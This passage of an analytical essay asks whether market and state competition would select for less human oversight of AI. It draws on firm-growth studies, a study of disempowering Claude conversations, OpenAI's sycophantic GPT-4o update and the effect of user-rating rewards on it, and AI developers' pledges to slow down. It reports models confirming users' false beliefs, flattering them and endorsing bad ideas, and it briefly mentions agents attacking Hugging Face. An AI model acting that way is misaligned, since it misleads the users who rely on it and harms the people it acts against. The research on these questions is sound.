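### Profit, growth and closure

Profit predicts growth even less well than productivity does. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, followed American firms founded in 2004 through their first eight years. Productivity accounted for 19 to 21 per cent of the variation in their growth, and profitability for about 1.4 per cent. Similarly, Secchi and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, found that more efficient industrial firms in Italy and France stayed more profitable but hardly grew faster. Like the lenders that pay out their profits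 to shareholders, these firms made more money without taking over the market.

The estimates for new American firms also imply roughly how fast more productive firms would take over a market. A firm that stayed 10 per cent more productive than its rivals grew about 0.3 percentage points a year faster. At that rate, such firms would need more than 3,000 years to go from 1 to 99 per cent of a market. Firms twice as productive as their rivals would need about 460 years. These figures are very uncertain. When Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri compared each firm only with its own record in other years, they found no significant advantage from a high level of productivity.

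The calculation leaves out closures, which add somewhat to selection. The more productive of the new American firms were more likely to survive, but productivity explained only a modest part of the variation in closures, and profitability had no significant effect. In *The shadow of death*, a study of Portuguese manufacturers over ten years, Carreira and Teixeira (2009) found that the market does force unproductive firms out, but a sizeable portion of them stay open.

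This evidence counts against Friedman's claim that firms far from maximising their returns soon disappear. It also counts against any forecast that companies keeping people in charge will fail within a few years because they are somewhat less efficient. Lenders that rely on heavy human review could survive for a long time in markets like these.

Nearly all the productivity growth in the four countries came from changes inside firms, but this does not count against the idea that light review spreads by imitation. Managers could have made those changes by copying a rival, working out their best reply or learning from their own mistakes, and the method cannot distinguish between these. It would help to know when lenders dropped human review. Lenders that copy should drop it soon after a visible competitor has done well without it, while lenders that calculate should drop it when costs or rules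 change, even if no competitor has done so.

Manufacturers in the 2000s may also be a poor guide to AI companies. Among the new American firms, productivity accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in growth in low-tech industries and 11 per cent in high-tech ones, which suggests that selection on productivity is weaker in high-tech industries. But a young industry can grow much faster than the ones in these studies. If one company's sales triple every year and its rival's double, the first company's share of their combined sales rises from half to nine-tenths in about five and a half years. A gap like that could justify predicting a fast takeover in a selection model of AI companies, provided that the faster company grew because it gave people less control, and not because it had a better product or more money.

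### States and the citizens they need

MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2024) argue in *Anarchy as Architect* that competition between states, together with the technology available to them, shapes states' internal structure.

If they are right, competition protects citizens as long as a state needs healthy, educated and reasonably content people to keep up with its rivals. If AI systems did the work and the fighting, that protection would end. Competition would even work against citizens if money spent on schools and hospitals left less for computing power and weapons.

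Elimination alone would bring this about far too slowly to matter. Suppose states that neglect their citizens have a 1 per cent chance of disappearing in any decade, and other states have a 2 per cent chance. The neglectful states would take about 9,000 years to go from 1 to 99 per cent of all states. For the change to happen within a lifetime, governments would have to copy one another or act on forecasts. Copying and forecasting can be hard to separate. When Japan's government built a European-style army, schools and courts after 1868, it was copying successful states, but it was also acting on a forecast, because its leaders had seen foreign powers force concessions on China.

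Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why an automated state might respond less to its citizens, and these lead to different predictions. If governments concede less because they no longer need people's labour and taxes, citizens should lose influence in secure states as well as in threatened ones. If competition between states is the cause, citizens should lose influence first in states with dangerous rivals, and the loss should slow when a rivalry ends.

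No state has automated enough of its work to test whether having hostile neighbours changes how automation affects citizens' influence. The nearest substitute is to compare countries that live off oil revenue and have hostile neighbours with those that do not. These countries still need soldiers, police and officials, so the comparison would probably understate the effect that full automation could have on citizens' influence.

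### What users approve of

Users' approval is one possible source of selection on AI systems, and there is direct evidence about it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

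Sharma and colleagues consider a conversation disempowering if it leads people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. Examples include Claude confirming a user's belief that intelligence agencies are following them, declaring a user's partner "toxic", or repeatedly writing messages for a user to send to a romantic interest.

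| What the conversations contained | Share |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in a crisis | about 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
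| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% |

Even at these low rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates are approximate because Claude itself classified the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of a person's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, because rating everything "mild" would pass for every conversation except the severe ones. Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation separately, so they would have missed anyone who regretted following Claude's advice and never came back to say so.

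A person who lets Claude manage their romantic relationship has lost some control over their own life, which is different from people losing the ability to correct a bank or a government. Sharma and colleagues suggest how the two might connect. They expect that people who work alone will first lose out to teams of people and AI systems. If the people in those teams leave the judgements to the AI, economically and culturally important work could drift away from human values even though people still formally do it. Their data do not test this, because consumer conversations seldom show what happens inside companies.

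To look for a trend, they classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Part of the increase occurred because conversations about risky subjects became more common, but the share also rose within those subjects.

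The cause is unclear. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it built up over several months. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started giving ratings. The share can also rise because other kinds of rated conversation become less common. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 show signs of disempowerment and 400 are rated to complain that the model failed at a task. If a better model reduces the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the share showing disempowerment rises from 5 to about 7 per cent. An increase in this share is therefore weak evidence that selection is making the models worse.

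Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs, judgements or actions. They also rated conversations above average when they had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's guidance in ways that conflicted with their values, which they often said they regretted. This suggests that users give lower ratings for harm only when they notice it. The ratings fit Cowen's expectation that people would spread the AI systems that please them.

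### From approval to inheritance

Approval becomes selection only if it affects the next model. Developers often train a preference model, which predicts the responses people would prefer, and use its scores to train the AI that users talk to. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations designed to lead an AI to disempower the user. For each conversation, they generated 32 responses with Claude Sonnet 4.5, then selected the preference model's top-scoring response from larger and larger samples of the 32.

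Stronger selection by the preference model had little effect on the share of disempowering responses. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, and on these prompts that seems to have removed most of the bias in users' ratings. But the preference model did not favour less disempowering responses either, so selecting with it would not remove any disempowering tendencies a model already had. The program that judged the responses was also inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect in either direction.

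OpenAI let users' ratings influence training more directly, and the model got worse. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measured results were good and users in a trial had seemed to like it.

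The training in this episode fits a selection model well. El and Zou created the same process with simulated audiences, but here real users supplied the approval. OpenAI's explanation does not show that competition played any part, and a monopoly might have trained its model the same way. To find out whether competition mattered, a researcher would need to know what OpenAI's managers said about competitors when they approved the new reward, or whether developers that face less competition rely less on ratings.

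The withdrawal is an example of people correcting an AI system quickly, as Boudry and Friederich would expect of a domesticated one. It was easy because the flattery was obvious to anyone who used the model, OpenAI still had the earlier version, and three days was too short for anyone to reorganise their work around the new one. If lenders' staff gradually forget how to assess a loan, the public would not see it happening, and lenders could not recover the skill by restoring an earlier version. The episode is therefore good evidence that developers can reverse a sudden, visible change, but it provides little evidence about slow changes.

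### Developers who promise to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that other leaders of American AI companies, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown.

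This looks like the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where companies race if they expect their rivals to race and hold back if they expect them to hold back. The call also came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If the attack convinced company leaders that the danger was greater than they had thought, the model would predict more interest in restraint.

But a company gives up almost nothing by voicing support for restraint, and one that plans to race also benefits if its rivals slow down. In the two-firm race, for example, an unsafe firm earns twice as much against a safe rival as against an unsafe one. Safe and unsafe firms would therefore both praise restraint, so the praise does not distinguish them.

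Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh offer another explanation, that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A leading company might support a binding slowdown because it would keep its lead. If so, support should be strongest among the leading companies and fade in any company that falls behind. If fear of a shared disaster is the reason, support should rise with each company's own estimate of the danger, whatever its position.

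Costly decisions are better evidence than statements, but most of them also fit more than one explanation:

| What a developer does | As a best reply | As foresight | As selection | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a promise to pause | Rivals have caught up, so keeping the promise now costs too much. | It expects rivals to continue, so pausing alone would not remove the danger. | It copies companies that grew faster without such a promise. | Whether it restores the promise once rivals make and keep the same one |
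| Pauses training after an accident | It fears lawsuits, new rules or losing customers. | It expects its pause to lead rivals to pause. | It copies companies that paused and did well. | Whether it also pauses after accidents that the public never hears about |
| Withholds a finished model | Expected damage to its own business exceeds expected sales. | It wants to avoid provoking rivals into speeding up. | Careless companies have lost customers, and the cautious ones remain. | Whether it keeps developing and using the model internally |

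The last row matters because a company can withhold a model from the public without slowing its development, as in Fudenberg and Koh's version with hidden progress. An outside observer who counts releases would mistake this for restraint.

There are also too few leading developers to draw many firm conclusions from statistics. If five companies each loosened or tightened their safety rules independently, and either change was equally likely, all five would move in the same direction one time in 16, even without competitive pressure. Five years of records on five companies would give 25 yearly observations. The study of new American firms had 3,720, and its estimate of how much a lasting productivity advantage helps a firm grow was still uncertain. Researchers could learn more from the thousands of companies that use AI, by comparing similar firms that keep different amounts of human review.

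Much of the evidence about AI developers' motives comes from their own explanations. A company would rather say that it paused for safety than that it feared a lawsuit, or that its rivals forced it to break a promise than that it wanted the revenue. Dated internal records would be more useful. If a company's forecast of its rivals' plans changed before its policy did, foresight becomes a more likely explanation. If a rival's success came first and managers discussed it, they were probably copying. If the only change was in how much the company would lose by keeping its promise, the decision looks like a best reply. Evaluators working inside the companies could save these records at the time of each decision, before anyone knows which explanation will suit the company best.
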